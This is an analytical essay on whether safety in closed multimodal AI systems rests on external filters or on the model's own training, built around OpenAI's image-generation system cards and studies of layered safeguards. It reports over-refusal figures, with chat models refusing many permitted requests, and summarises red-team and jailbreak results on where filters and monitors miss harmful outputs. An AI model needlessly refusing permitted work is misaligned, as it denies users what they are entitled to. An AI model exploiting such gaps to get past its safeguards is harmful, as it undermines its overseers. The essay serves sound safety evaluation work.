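# Whether safety in closed multimodal models rests on filters or on the model's own training

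## How a closed multimodal system handles a harmful request

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of content, such as text, images or sound. ChatGPT users, for example, can show it a photograph and ask about it, or describe a scene and get a picture back. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their leading multimodal models closed. They do not publish the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine what a model does, and outsiders can use the models only through an app or an API (a programming interface through which other software sends requests).

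Users sometimes ask these systems for content that breaks the provider's policy, such as a sexual image of a real person or a diagram for building a weapon. Providers train the model to decline such requests and also add filters, which are separate checks on the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced an openly released model for such checks, calls this combination "defense in depth". Researchers disagree about how much protection each part provides. Some hold that most of it comes from the filters and that the model's own training adds little.

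An input filter can stop a request before the main model acts on it, and an output filter can withhold what the main model has produced. Either action is called a block, and the user often sees only an error or an empty response. In a trained refusal, the main model itself writes a reply declining the request. Internal alignment is the safe behaviour that training has put into the main model's weights, and it remains when every filter is off.

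### Reading images and making them

Some multimodal systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4o before it gained image generation, read images and answer in text. The harm can be in the answer, for example in instructions based on a photographed label, or in the uploaded picture. Because the main model answers in text, it can write a refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (the developer's account of the model's risks, tests and safeguards) describes safeguards at both the model level and the level of the system around it.

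Other systems end with a model that outputs an image. That model can draw what the user asked for or something milder, but any text explanation has to come from another component, usually a language model or a filter placed in front of it. The same policy can therefore depend on quite different mechanisms in the two kinds of system, even within one app.

### One request through ChatGPT Images 2.5

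OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), dated 8 September, gives the fullest recent description of an image-producing stack. CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026) reported the launch of a successor on 4 November, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it. The layout below describes version 2.5.

Suppose a user uploads a press photograph of a politician and asks for a realistic picture of her stuffing a ballot box. OpenAI says convincing political deepfakes of real people violate its usage policies.

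Before the request reaches the image model, a large language model (LLM) does the first check, for whether the request violates policy. OpenAI also mentions "special-purpose safety prompts" at this step, which suggests that the LLM receives the policy as written instructions. OpenAI does not name the LLM or say whether it receives the uploaded photograph along with the text. If the LLM finds a violation, the user gets a refusal and the image model never runs. OpenAI calls this step "upstream refusals". In the terms above, it is a block, because a separate check stopped the request.

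A request that passes goes on to the image generation system, where what OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model examines all the text and every image that the generator would receive. OpenAI trained this multimodal model to reason about content policy and the intent of a prompt. OpenAI also describes a combined analysis of pictures and prompt, aimed at malicious edits. This matters for the ballot-box request because the photograph is harmless on its own, and so perhaps is a sentence about putting papers in a box, but combining them produces the forgery. If the safety reasoning model finds a violation, generation does not start, and again the user sees no picture.

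The generator then draws an image, which the user does not see yet. OpenAI offers two generators, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst for precise work and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare for speed. No filter changes what the generator draws, so whether the image shows the forged scene or something harmless, such as the politician casting an ordinary vote, depends on the generator's weights and the wording of the prompt it receives. When OpenAI tested prompts written to provoke violations, a harmless picture was the most common outcome.

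Last, the safety reasoning model checks the finished image. If it finds a violation, the system withholds the image. Otherwise, the user sees it, even if it is a violating forgery that the model missed.

To a user, a block at the input and a block at the output can look much alike. For example, a developer who posted *API Issue* on OpenAI's forum had asked an earlier OpenAI image model for six pictures and received only an error that began "Your request was rejected by the safety system." API customers can also partly control how strict the filtering is. OpenAI's API reference lists a moderation setting with the default value "auto" and a less restrictive value, "low", so two customers can send the same prompt to the same generator and have it filtered differently.

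OpenAI also reviews some activity after the fact. For biological risks, automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns of misuse, and the company suspends some of the accounts involved. This can keep a user from coming back, but a review of usage patterns doesn't replace checking each image.

### What training puts into the model

With every filter off, the model's safety depends on what training did to its weights. A developer first trains the model on a very large body of text and images, which teaches it to produce all kinds of content, including harmful content. Safety training follows. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model example requests and the answers it should give, including polite refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Ramnauth, Brščić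 and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, also describe a variant in which the model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles. They point out that all such methods give only statistical assurance. The training examples cover only a small sample of what users might ask, and a model can fail on requests they don't cover or decline requests that the policy allows (over-refusal).

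Refusal training teaches a model to judge the request. This works poorly when the same question could come from a student or from someone planning harm, since the model must either answer in full or decline. OpenAI's alternative is the safe completion, a harmless reply in place of the harmful one requested. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the company's paper on the method, describes training that starts with supervised examples in which the model reasons about the policy text. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward that falls in proportion to the severity of harm in the output and rises when the answer helps, either directly or indirectly, for example by pointing to a safer way to reach the same goal. A model trained this way may explain a topic in general terms but leave out steps that someone could act on. OpenAI found that GPT-5, trained with the new method, was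 safer on dual-use questions than its predecessor o3, and that its remaining failures were less severe. The two models differ in more than their safety training, so this comparison alone cannot isolate the method's effect, but the paper also reports controlled experiments that support the same conclusion. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider research shift in this direction, prompted partly by findings that refusal-centred training can be shallow and brittle.

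Most of that work concerns text. For images, the closest equivalent to a safe completion is a milder picture. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* finds that Google's image model Nano Banana Pro often renders a safer scene than the one in the prompt, whereas ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 tends either to block the request or to let the harmful image through. The report describes Nano Banana Pro as "modifying prompts", but an outside tester cannot be sure that the model itself does this, because a separate component could rewrite the prompt before it reaches the generator and give the same result.

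### Layers that are hard to place

Several safeguards could be classed as either filters or training. A workable rule is to identify the main model, then count a safeguard as training if it works through that model's weights and as a filter if it doesn't. Ramnauth and colleagues use a similar principle when they sort safeguards by where control is located.

When a user requests a harmful image, a chat model can refuse to call the image generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generation added to GPT-4o in March 2025, names the chat model as the "first line of defense" and attributes its refusals to post-training. Such a refusal is part of the chat model's internal alignment, but it is an external layer for the image generator, which would behave the same without it. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide explains that a developer can have a general-purpose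 model call the generator as a tool, or can send a prompt straight to the generator through the Image API. On the direct route, no chat model decides whether to call the generator, so its training to refuse cannot help.

GPT-4o is slightly harder to classify. OpenAI described its image generator as natively embedded in the model, unlike the older DALL·E generators, so the part that refused requests and the part that drew images may have shared weights. But the same document describes the chat model calling an image generation tool, with filters between the call and the image, and OpenAI was able to measure the safety stack with and without the chat model's refusals. The tool call is therefore still a usable boundary, and the refusals can be classified as internal to the chat model and external to the generator.

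A filter is still a filter when it is itself a trained multimodal model. OpenAI's safety reasoning model for images appears to belong to the same line as Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI described in October 2025 and was then using for image generation and for its video generator Sora 2. A traditional safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy behind the labels, whereas Safety Reasoner gets the policy as text each time it runs. OpenAI trained it by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts, and can now change the policy without retraining it. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute. But Safety Reasoner's training is in its own weights, so if OpenAI switched it off, the generator would draw exactly what it would have drawn before the filter was added. The dispute over filters and training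 is therefore about whether safety comes from the generator's own training or from that of a second model watching it.

A safety instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of the user's messages, works through the model's general tendency to follow instructions. It is neither a filter, because it cannot stop anything by itself, nor internal alignment, because it does not change the weights. Ramnauth and colleagues note that a developer can request a behaviour in a prompt but cannot guarantee it. Such instructions are best counted separately, so a fair test of internal alignment must remove them as well as the filters. The "safety prompts" in OpenAI's upstream check are instructions to the checking model, so they are part of the filter.

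Removing harmful material from the training data counts as internal, since it affects the weights and the effect remains when the filters are off. For Images 2.5, OpenAI used safety classifiers to exclude or reduce explicit material, including sexual content involving minors, and OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card describes much the same for video. These classifiers run before training, not when a user submits a request. Their effect differs from a trained refusal, because a model trained on few images of some kind may draw them badly or draw something else, which an observer could mistake for a safe completion. Data filtering is also the only safety measure that the Images 2.5 card describes for the generators' own training. OpenAI may well have done more, but the card doesn't describe any refusal or safe-completion training for Sunburst or Flare.

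### OpenAI's changing first step

Over eighteen months, OpenAI described the first layer of its image stack in three different ways.

| Date | System | What declines the request first | What checks it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 4o image generation | The chat model, through its safety training | Text and image classifiers on the prompt; classifiers and a reasoning monitor on the output |
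| April 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.0 | Safety classifiers | A safety reasoning model on inputs and output |
| September 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.5 | LLM-based policy checks | A safety reasoning model on inputs and output |

Between the first row and the second, the opening step changed from a trained refusal to a filter. OpenAI no longer lists chat model refusals among the layers of its image safety stack, but this doesn't show that chat models stopped refusing. OpenAI still says that it trains its models to respond safely, and its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports such training in one part of the product. That system had an instant mode and a thinking mode, in which a model reasons and uses tools before the image appears. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones through safe completions, and gave this as the reason thinking mode produced violating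 images less often. By the rule above, that behaviour is internal to the thinking model.

The change from April to September looks smaller but may matter more for telling the layers apart. The two cards describe the upstream layer in nearly the same sentence, except that "safety text classifiers" appears in one and "safety prompts" in the other. A classifier is a separate component, but an LLM with a safety prompt could be either a separate model or the chat model itself under special instructions. If it is the chat model, its ordinary safety training would affect its decision. OpenAI has not published enough to show which it is. Since the company presents this layer as a check that runs before the request reaches the image model, it counts as an input filter.

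### Filters that the host adds

A company that hosts another company's model may add its own safety filter. Google, for example, offers Anthropic's Claude models on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, a cloud service for businesses. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier that Google runs on requests to every Anthropic model it hosts. The classifier checks the images customers send for suspected child sexual abuse material, but does not check Claude's answers. Google states that this classifier is separate from the filters Anthropic ships with its models. When the classifier finds a match, the customer receives a notice of prohibited content instead of a reply from Claude.

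Google Cloud adds that filters of this kind "don't directly influence the model's behavior" and directs customers to system instructions if they want to steer the model. The response to an image sent to Claude on this platform can therefore depend on Google's filter, Anthropic's filters, Claude's own training and perhaps a customer's system prompt. The same image sent through Anthropic's own API may get a different result, even though the model's weights are identical.

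## What it means for safety to rest mainly on one layer

The view that filters do most of the work usually turns up as a remark in a paper about something else. Written out as an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Closed multimodal systems have input and output filters.
2. Without those filters, the main model would often produce violating output, meaning content that breaks the provider's policy.
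3. Safety training is thinner for images than for text.
4. So the safety of these systems rests mainly on the filters.

### Who supports the argument and who opposes it

Premise 1 is hardly in dispute. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), a paper on detecting harm from a model's internal states, describes separate guard models on inputs and outputs as the way most production systems handle safety. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, describe the same layout and also give a theoretical reason to believe premise 2. In their account, the usual training methods make harmful answers less probable without bringing the probability to zero, so whatever the model could produce before safety training it can still produce afterwards. Premise 2 needs more than that. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a million tries can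 still produce one, but it doesn't do so often. Their experiments also count against leaning on filters. As they spent more computation on filtering the answers of text models, the rate of harmful output fell and then levelled off above zero. (They identified harm by keywords, so the exact level means little.)

For images, the evidence for premise 2 is more direct. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Alibaba's Qwen image editor, a local copy of the openly released model and the commercial API based on it, with 5,940 editing requests, some harmful and some not. The local copy returned an edited picture every time. The API returned persistent errors for 6.8% of requests, which the researchers take as a sign of a basic content filter. But the study didn't check whether the returned pictures were harmful, and premise 2 is about harmful output. *Does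 Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the lack of refusals. In open models that both interpret and generate images, generation runs through a separate pipeline, which makes it structurally difficult for the model to refuse. Both findings concern open-weight models, and a closed model may have had more safety training.

Premise 3 draws on work such as *MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which found that models refuse a harmful request less often when part of it is a picture than when it is all text. This held for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash as well as for open-weight models. *MMALIGNER* argues that external guardrails "merely circumvent the model's intrinsic defects". However, it studied models that read images, so its finding doesn't automatically apply to models that draw them.

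*SafeGen* (2025) comes closest to stating this conclusion, saying that current text-to-image systems "rely heavily on after-the-fact filtering". The remark appears in the introduction, and no measurement supports it. The paper's remedy is odd given that remark, since half of it is an input filter, a classifier that screens prompts before the image model runs. For models that read images and answer in text, *Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that output filters block most of the harmful content that earlier defences miss.

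Other researchers give the model's own training more weight. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) presents guard models as a complement to internal alignment, needed because alignment doesn't cover every risk in every application. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, goes further, arguing that a monitor adds nothing when it catches a request the model would have refused anyway. Karne gave Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B-IT 647 harmful text requests, eight times each, with no filter in front. The model answered 60 of them (9.3%) at least once, which is hard to reconcile with premise 2 for plainly worded text. All seven safety monitors that Karne tested caught requests the model refuses more often than requests it answers. For the text filters, the ratio between the two catch rates ranged from 1.1 to 6.4. This work covers only text and open-weight models,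 so it has little direct bearing on image generators.

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) sorted the refusals of two closed systems, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5, into blocks and trained refusals, and its results partly support both views. When the task was to produce an image, all refusals were blocks. When it was to produce text, most of GPT-5's were trained refusals, while most of Gemini-2.5's were still blocks.

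Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Premise 2 concerns how much harmful output would get through without filters. Showing that safety rests *mainly* on filters also requires knowing how much would get through without the training, and none of the premises covers that. Premise 3 compares images with text, but the conclusion needs a comparison of filters with training. Filters may also be weaker for images. Yang, Wu and colleagues found that complete Google and OpenAI systems, including any filters they have, stopped most edits with harmful written instructions but fewer than a quarter of neutral edits to unsafe pictures.

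### Four senses of "rests mainly on"

The people quoted above also don't all make the same claim. Lee and colleagues count how often each layer blocked something, whereas Karne cares about what a filter catches that the model would have let through. An invented example helps distinguish these two meanings and two others.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 harmful prompts and can switch the filters and the safety training on and off separately, which outsiders normally cannot do with a closed system. F is the input and output filters, counted as one layer, and T is the safety training. V is the number of prompts for which the user sees a violating output.

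| Layers switched on | Violating outputs |
|---|---|
| Neither | V(0) = 800 |
| Training only | V(T) = 200 |
| Filters only | V(F) = 80 |
| Both | V(FT) = 30 |

The residual rate is the share of test prompts that still end in a violating output shown to the user. With both layers on, it is 3%.

The next table gives a formula for each sense. B is the number of requests the filters block in the running system, and R is the number the model refuses. For a particular harm h, t is the largest number of violating outputs the evaluator would accept.

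| Which layer ... | Filters | Training |
|---|---|---|
| stops most requests? | B / (B + R) | R / (B + R) |
| adds most when the other is present? | V(T) − V(FT) = 170 | V(F) − V(FT) = 50 |
| does most alone? | V(0) − V(F) = 720 | V(0) − V(T) = 600 |
| is indispensable for harm h? | V(FT) ≤ t < V(T), counting only h | V(FT) ≤ t < V(F), counting only h |

The share of stopped requests is the easiest of the four to observe, because a filter's block and a trained refusal often look different from outside. It is also the only one that can't be determined from the first table, since B and R depend on which layer sees the request first.

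A provider that already runs both layers may want to know what it would lose by dropping one. Removing the filters adds 170 violating outputs, and removing the training adds 50. A layer's incremental catch is this increase as a share of the 800 violating outputs that the bare model would produce, which is 21% for the filters and 6% for the training. OpenAI made half of this comparison when it measured GPT-4o's image safety stack with and without the chat model's refusals.

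How much each layer would prevent on its own matters to someone who can use only one. By that measure, the filters and the training are much closer, because the training alone would have prevented 600 violations.

Whether a layer is indispensable depends partly on how many violating outputs the evaluator would accept. Suppose all 1,000 prompts concern the same harm. If the evaluator would accept 100 violating outputs, the filters are indispensable and the training isn't, since 200 get through without the filters but only 80 without the training. Both layers are indispensable if the limit is 50, while the system could lose either one if the limit is 250. Providers tolerate far less of some harms than of others, and almost none of sexual images of children, so they may be unable to remove a layer that looks marginal on average.

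### Dividing the credit

Together, the two layers prevent 770 violations (800 − 30). Removing one layer at a time gives a sum of only 220 (170 + 50), while testing each layer alone gives 1,320 (720 + 600). Neither sum equals 770 because some violations would be prevented by either layer alone. Removing one layer doesn't count these violations, since the other layer still prevents them, and testing each layer alone counts them twice.

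Adding the layers one at a time gives the right total, but the credit each layer gets depends on the order. If the filters come first, they get 720 and the training gets the remaining 50. If the training comes first, it gets 600 and the filters get 170. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) reports a test of this kind on a research agent, with guards added in one fixed order. The input guard came first and raised the defence score from 32.41% to 45.06%. The next guard raised it to 48.43%. The paper concludes that most of the safety gain occurs at the input stage. That may be so, but the input guard was also the only one tested with no other guard already in place, so it got full credit for attacks that later guards might also have stopped.

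A standard remedy is the Shapley value, named after the author of a 1953 paper on dividing the gains from cooperation. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026), which applies it to a different problem, defines it as a component's average marginal contribution over all possible orders. With two layers there are only two orders:

- Filters: (720 + 170) / 2 = 445
- Training: (600 + 50) / 2 = 325

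These add up to 770. The filters' share is 58%, which is a majority, but perhaps not what most people would mean by "mainly". The average is a fair way to divide credit, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a provider removed a layer.

The filters come out ahead of the training whether one removes a layer, tests it alone or takes the average. Their lead is V(T) − V(F) in all three cases, here 120, so with two layers these measures always agree about which is ahead. The two middle rows of the first table, the results with training only and with filters only, therefore show which layer does more. But the ratio is 3.4 to 1 when one removes a layer and only 1.2 to 1 when one tests each alone, so whether safety rests *mainly* on the filters depends on which measure one chooses.

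With three layers, the agreement no longer holds. Suppose the input filter and the output filter catch exactly the same requests. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so each looks worthless, but removing both adds 170 violating outputs. In the argument about closed systems, the filters count as a single layer. A developer who reports on each filter separately may make both look less important than they are together.

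### What "switched off" means

The four results in the first table also depend on how the tester treats the cases that a switched-off layer would have decided. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) measured this effect in a gateway that their own group had built to protect AI agents from malicious instructions hidden in the text that external tools return. The gateway's earlier stages pass borderline cases to a classifier. When the researchers switched the classifier off and treated the borderline cases as allowed, 674 of the gateway's 25,000 decisions changed. When they left those cases unresolved, so that the gateway's default rule blocked most of them, 135 changed. When they used the gateway's own fallback, which treats a case with no verdict as if the classifier had judged it malicious, only 12 changed.

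They also kept the classifier in place but replaced its answers with a constant, either always "benign" or always "malicious". This showed that its verdicts could affect at most 152 decisions, so most of the 674 came from the change in how the gateway routed borderline cases. They reviewed 19 layered defences and found that 16 had been tested by removing or isolating parts to measure each part's contribution, but only one came with a full account of what happens to the inputs that a missing part would have handled.

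Switching off the filters of a closed multimodal system has to mean letting requests and outputs pass through unchecked. If the system instead refused everything when its filter failed, the provider would see no extra violations and would learn nothing about the model. Training is harder to switch off because it is part of the weights, so the usual substitute is a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to decline harmful ones. A model with no instruction training would give different values of V(0) and V(F) than a helpful-only model, since it might fail to produce the harmful content simply because it didn't follow the prompt.

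### Masking

In a running system, the layers act one after another. When an earlier layer stops a request, nobody sees what a later layer would have done with it. This masking affects any comparison of layers that counts what each one stopped.

If adding a layer never causes a violation, the invented totals determine how the layers overlap. Either layer alone would stop the same 550 of the 800 prompts that give violating output with neither layer. Only the filters would stop another 170, and only the training would stop another 50. The remaining 30 get past both.

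Suppose all the filtering happens at the input, leaving aside the 200 prompts that were never going to cause a violation. The filters block 720 requests, and the model sees the other 80 and refuses 50. A tester who counts blocks and refusals finds that the filters account for 94% of everything stopped. If the same filtering happens at the output instead, and catches the same prompts there, the model refuses 600 requests and the filters block 170, so the training accounts for 78%. The same 30 prompts get through in both cases, and neither layer has become better or worse.

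Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5 showed only blocks when asked for images, and they suggest that extra filters on image generation may be responsible. This finding calls for caution because, if those filters act first, the model's training might have stopped many of the same requests. A count of blocks and refusals also misses cases where training leads the model to produce a harmless picture, the most common outcome in OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5.

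Masking also limits what better training can achieve. In the example, even a perfectly trained model could prevent only 80 violations, compared with 50 now, because the input filters block the rest before they reach it. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found a severe case of this in their gateway, where neither repairing a fault in the classifier nor replacing it with a much stronger one appreciably changed the results. A later layer that stops few requests may be weak, or the earlier layers may leave it few to stop.

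### Layers that miss the same requests

The overlap between two layers has to be measured by testing them together, because separate tests cannot establish it. In the example, the filters' recall (the share of violating outputs they catch) is 90%, and the training prevents 75% of the same 800. If the two failed independently, 0.10 × 0.25 × 800 = 20 violating outputs would get past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents this product rule as the arithmetic behind defence in depth, and complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The example has 30 violating outputs, so the layers fail together somewhat more often than independence would predict. The same two test scores would fit any figure from 0, where the training prevents everything the filters would miss, to 80, where it adds nothing to them.

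There is reason to expect that safety layers will sometimes fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites an older result on software reliability by Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that differences in difficulty between cases are enough to make independently written programs fail on the same ones. A harmful request whose purpose is hard to recognise may well get past both a filter and a trained model for the same reason. Karne found that 15 of 21 pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than they would if their failures were independent.

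However, safeguards that are weak against the same kinds of behaviour when tested separately don't necessarily fail on the same prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes these shared weaknesses from joint failure on a single prompt. A violation gets through a deployed system only when every layer fails on the same prompt, so measuring this risk requires giving every layer the same prompts.

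### What a successful attack reveals

Researchers trying to defeat safeguards, including Yang, Wang and colleagues, have obtained harmful output from complete commercial systems with several layers of protection. People on either side of the dispute can cite such results as support, either because the filters evidently failed or because the model's training evidently didn't stop it from producing the content.

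Both readings are correct but limited. When a request succeeds, every layer in its path has failed to stop it, but the success doesn't show which layer was weakest. A second system might have the two middle results swapped, with 80 violating outputs on training only and 200 on filters only, while the other two results stay at 800 and 30. In that system, the training does more than the filters by every measure that compares these results. A tester who could see only the finished systems would still find 30 successes in each.

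The 30 successes show that each layer alone would have let at least those 30 requests through. They provide no evidence about a layer that the request never reached, such as the chat model when a prompt goes straight to the image generator.

Failed attacks are also hard to interpret. When a request succeeds against an open-weight model without filters but fails against a closed system, the filters may have blocked it, but the closed model may also have had better safety training. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test the same closed model with its filters off.

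## What developers' own figures show

Premise 2 concerns what the main model would produce with its filters off. Only the developer of a closed system can switch off its filters, and OpenAI has published several tests that at least partly separate the layers. All of these figures are self-reported, since OpenAI wrote or commissioned the prompts, graded the results and chose what to publish. The figures also cover only OpenAI's systems and may not hold for Google's or anyone else's, since Lee and colleagues' results for text tasks differed between GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5.

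### GPT-4o image generation, with and without the chat model's refusals

In March 2025 OpenAI tested the safety stack of GPT-4o's image generation on three sets of prompts. The first was an automated test built from thousands of conversations in which outside red teamers tried to make the system misbehave and were free to use tricks to get around its safeguards. The second contained thousands of synthetic conversations that probed each part of OpenAI's policy, some with uploaded images. The third contained text prompts meant to resemble real use.

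For each set, OpenAI reported results with the filters alone and with the filters plus the chat model's refusals. It used two scores. "Not_unsafe" is the share of cases in which the system did not produce violating output, and "not_overrefuse" is the share in which it did not refuse a request that the policy allows. On the red teamers' conversations, the filters alone scored 0.955 and 0.941. With the chat model's refusals added, the scores were 0.971 and 0.856. Subtracting each score from 1 gives the failure rates:

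| Prompt set | Violating output, filters only | Violating output, refusals added | Over-refusal, filters only | Over-refusal, refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teamers' conversations | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Prompts resembling real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the red teamers' conversations, the chat model's refusals cut violating output by 1.6 percentage points, a little over a third of what the filters had let through, but raised over-refusal by 8.5 points. If OpenAI calculated both rates over the same conversations, which it doesn't state, the model refused about five allowed requests for every violating output it prevented. On the synthetic conversations, the ratio was above ten to one. On the prompts resembling real use, the refusals changed neither rate much.

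OpenAI's test leaves premise 2 open, although its results seem to suggest that training adds little. In the notation of the invented example, OpenAI reported V(F), the result with filters only, and V(FT), the result with both layers. Premise 2 is about V(T), the result with the chat model's refusals on and the filters off, which OpenAI did not report. If adding filters never causes a violation, V(T) on the red teamers' conversations was at least 2.9%. The published scores set no upper limit, so the chat model might have stopped nearly everything by itself, or very little.

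The chat model refused many allowed requests that the filters would have passed, so it presumably also refused many harmful requests that the filters would have blocked anyway. The 1.6 points don't include those refusals. The small gain may therefore reflect overlap between the layers more than weak training.

The filters' contribution is also hard to determine from the table. A violation rate of 4.5% with filters only doesn't mean that the filters caught 95.5% of violating images, because some conversations contained allowed requests and the generator may have responded to others with harmless images.

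OpenAI also broke the results down by type of harm, and the refusals helped most where the filters were weakest. In 1,266 red-team conversations about violent, abusive or hateful imagery, violating output fell from 8.6% to 4.8%, or from about 109 conversations to about 61. Over-refusal rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. In 364 conversations about erotic content, where the filters alone had let through only 2.9%, the refusals prevented about three more violations. The synthetic conversations show the same order. (For instructions on illicit activities there were only 25 red-team conversations, too few to show anything.)

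The prompts resembling real use don't fit this pattern. Although nobody wrote them to defeat the safeguards, they had the highest rate of violating output of the three sets, and refusals hardly lowered that rate. OpenAI doesn't explain why. The set may have contained more requests for forbidden content, or more borderline requests that neither the filters nor the chat model recognised.

### Images 2.0: testing the filters on pictures already drawn

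In April 2026, OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 with a design much better suited to premise 2. It wrote 3,112 prompts intended to produce violating images across all the types of harm it tracks, and let the system generate an image for each. A grader judged every image ten times, and OpenAI took the consensus. OpenAI then checked whether each filter would have caught the images judged to be violating, and only those. Because both filters were tested on the same images, neither one's blocks could hide how well the other worked.

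In instant mode, 685 of the 3,112 images (22.0%) violated policy. This is the closest thing to a published answer to premise 2 for an image generator. With the filters off, that share of prompts would have produced violating images, which is far too many for a public product. Still, most prompts did not produce a violation, even though all were designed to. The rate in ordinary use would be much lower, and OpenAI warns against reading the figure as an estimate of it.

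In thinking mode the rate was 6.7%, which OpenAI credits to safe-completion training. The first run produced so few violating images that OpenAI reran the same prompts to measure the filters more accurately, for a total of 6,944 generation attempts. That isn't a multiple of 3,112, the number of prompts, so some prompts counted more often than others. If OpenAI reran the more successful prompts more often, 6.7% is too high.

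| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image filter | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt filter | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the prompt filter only | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught by the image filter only | 129 (18.8%) | 184 (39.7%) |
| Caught by either | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
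| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Residual rate | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The percentages from the third row to the second-last are shares of the violating images, while the residual rate is a share of all images generated. OpenAI directly reports every row except two. The figures for images caught only by the image filter come from subtraction, and the residual rates come from OpenAI's reported safe-output rates of 99.1% and 99.2%.

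The image filter mattered more than the prompt filter in both modes. In instant mode, 156 violating images would have reached users without the image filter, compared with 87 without the prompt filter and 27 with both filters.

### Less violating output, but the same residual rate

The thinking model's training cut violating images by 70%, but the share of prompts for which the user saw a violating image (last row) barely changed, because the filters caught a smaller share of the remaining violations.

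The filters could be just as good in thinking mode and still have lower recall, because the thinking model probably turns the most easily recognised violations into something harmless and leaves the filters with the harder ones. The prompt filter's recall fell by 29 points and the image filter's by only 10, as one would expect if the remaining violations came mostly from innocently worded prompts. Alternatively, the prompt filter in thinking mode may read a version of the request that the thinking model has already rewritten. OpenAI doesn't say which text it tested.

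The filters missed 3.9% of violating images in instant mode. If they had missed the same share in thinking mode, the rate of violations remaining after filtering would have been 0.26%, but it was more than three times as high. The training and the filters therefore tended to fail on the same requests, unless some other feature of thinking mode makes violations harder to catch.

With some caution, the two modes can fill in the four results from the invented example. Here "training" means only the thinking model's safe-completion training.

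| Layers switched on | Measured as | Violating images shown per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Instant mode before filtering | 220 |
| Training only | Thinking mode before filtering | 67 |
| Filters only | Instant mode after filtering | 8.7 |
| Both | Thinking mode after filtering | 8.4 |

The filters alone would prevent 211 violations per 1,000 images, and the training alone would prevent 153. Adding the filters to the trained model would prevent another 58, while adding the training to the filters would prevent only another 0.3. The Shapley value, which averages each layer's effect alone and its effect when added to the other, attributes 64% of the prevented violations to the filters.

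An advocate of the filter view could use these four numbers to argue that the training is nearly redundant here, while an opponent could use them to argue that it does more than two-thirds of the job by itself. I put less weight on the 0.3 than on the other figures because it is based on only 27 images in one mode and 58 in the other.

 Sampling error alone could move it by about 4 per 1,000 in either direction, which is nearly half of the residual rate.

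The comparison has two other weaknesses. First, the modes differ in more than safety training. Thinking mode can search the web, use tools and produce several images from one prompt, and any of these could make violations more or less likely. Second, the row labelled "neither" does not describe a model without internal alignment. In all four rows, the generator's weights reflect whatever OpenAI did to its training data and whatever safety training the generator received. A helpful-only generator might have produced far more than 220 violating images per 1,000, so the table does not show how much the generator's own training reduced violations.

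The residual rate also leaves out a difference users would notice. The filters would have correctly blocked 21% of these images in instant mode but only 6% in thinking mode. Most of that difference comes from requests that produced a harmless picture in thinking mode instead of an error message.

### Whether the two filters miss the same images

The Images 2.0 figures also provide a test of whether the two filters fail independently. If they do, the share of violating images that gets past both should be close to the product of their separate miss rates. In instant mode, the image filter missed 12.7% of violating images and the prompt filter missed 22.8%, which gives a product of 2.9%, or about 20 images. In fact, 27 images (3.9%) got past both. If the filters failed independently, a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in twenty. In thinking mode, the product is 12.0%, or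 56 images, and 58 (12.5%) got past both.

The two filters are thus nearly independent, perhaps because one checks text and the other checks an image. Karne's text monitors, which were all applied to the same conversations, overlapped more. In OpenAI's test, the filters overlapped more with the thinking model's training than with each other.

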